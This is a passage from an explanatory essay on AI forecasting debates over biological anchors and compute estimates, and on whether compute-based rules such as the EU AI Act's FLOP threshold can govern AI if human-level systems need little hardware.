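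Vanessa Kosoy objected that this doesn't mean we can ignore methods. She doubted that the search programs of early computer chess could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, with any reasonable amount of extra computing power. The chess tests that Christiano cites support her. The 1995 champion program would have been far cheaper to run on modern hardware, but no practical amount of extra computing power would have brought it to the 2015 standard. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method improves with computing power only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point.

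Compute is a more meaningful measure of progress than the comparison with watts suggests, because within a family of artificial networks, more training compute predictably gives a lower loss. But nobody has established where a brain belongs on that scale. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against using the brain to estimate how much compute general intelligence needs, but much weaker against measuring progress in FLOP.

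In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky replies that Yudkowsky is mostly attacking assumptions the report doesn't make. He denies that the report's compute estimates depend on developers building AI in the way it describes. He also thinks that someone who expects AI sooner for other reasons needn't change their mind because of the report. Karnofsky values the method for the limits it sets and not for its median, as he indicates in the title of another essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

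Yudkowsky rejects estimates based on brain size even as upper limits. Such an estimate sets an upper limit for today's methods only if those methods can produce human intelligence at all, and he suspected they couldn't. In 2021 he guessed that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

That guess looks wrong so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress has mostly followed the scaling laws, without the kind of revolution in methods Yudkowsky expected. This comparison isn't entirely fair to him, because he was talking about the exact GPT design of the time, and developers have since changed how models learn and let them work for longer before answering. He had also named mixture-of-experts models as an advance that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he didn't expect them to succeed.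 They are now common among the largest models.

He also admitted that if the anchors carry no information, it is hard to see how he could know that Cotra's date was too late. He settled on two separate claims, that the method was uninformative and that he expected AI sooner for other reasons. He has been right that her date was too late, but better use of deep learning explains her error without the new kind of AI he had in mind.

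### What a small minimum would mean for policy

Governments that want to control dangerous AI often try to control computing power, because data centres are expensive and hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Such rules work best if capable AI needs a lot of computing power, and the brain is evidence that it may not. If a machine could learn with the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in a lifetime, its training would use a tenth of the EU's threshold.

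Steven Byrnes worries about running AI as well as training it. He thinks an RTX 4090 graphics card would probably be enough to run a machine as good at science as John von Neumann, and he gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming computer from 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or more. About 130,000 of the cards had already sold when he wrote in January 2023, mostly to individuals, so inspectors could not keep track of them all.

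Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus disagreed. Their median forecast, out of 108, was that a machine matching human ability would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That would take about 3,600 RTX 4090 cards, which would be much easier to regulate. Byrnes guesses that the forecasters assumed AI would reach human ability through size alone, without important new ideas. He admits that the question set a much lower standard than matching von Neumann, and that a very large language model might meet it. Since few forecasters gave their reasons, the median isn't strong evidence against him, but his own estimate also relies on guesses.

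Byrnes considers two reasons why a small minimum might not matter. A large cluster would presumably run a smarter AI than a gaming computer could, and responsible organisations with big machines might keep everyone else in check. He replies that an AI able to design a pandemic would be dangerous even if smarter ones existed. He also doubts that the owners of the smarter AIs would use them to protect everyone, since governments haven't managed to use their existing powers to stop risky research on viruses.

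The other reason is that the first human-level AI will probably be inefficient and need one of the world's largest clusters, so regulators should look there. Byrnes thinks a small company or university group could find a much better algorithm first. That is possible, but progress since 2020 has come mainly from using more compute and improving familiar methods, which makes the large clusters more likely. His stronger reply is that a rule that covers the first system may not cover later copies. Once a trained model's parameters leak, other people can run and modify it with far less compute than its training took.

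Training could also take much less computation if someone found a learning method whose efficiency was closer to a human's. Byrnes points out that raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio is several hundred million. By Byrnes's estimate, a brain performs 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, which a thousand gaming cards running at full speed could perform in two weeks.

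A FLOP threshold can't deal with this problem unless it keeps falling as methods improve. Some proposals try to slow the improvement itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the size of training runs and banning research that makes superintelligence easier to build. A research ban would address Byrnes's concern more directly, but research is much harder to monitor than data centres because a better algorithm may start as one person's idea.

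Nobody knows how low a limit on computer hardware would have to be to prevent AGI. The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* observes that nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium they can safely keep in one place, but that no such science exists for computers. According to the post, a single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly safe and the ten largest supercomputers are almost certainly not. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that would explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Ruling that out would require a lower bound on the minimum computing power needed for general intelligence.
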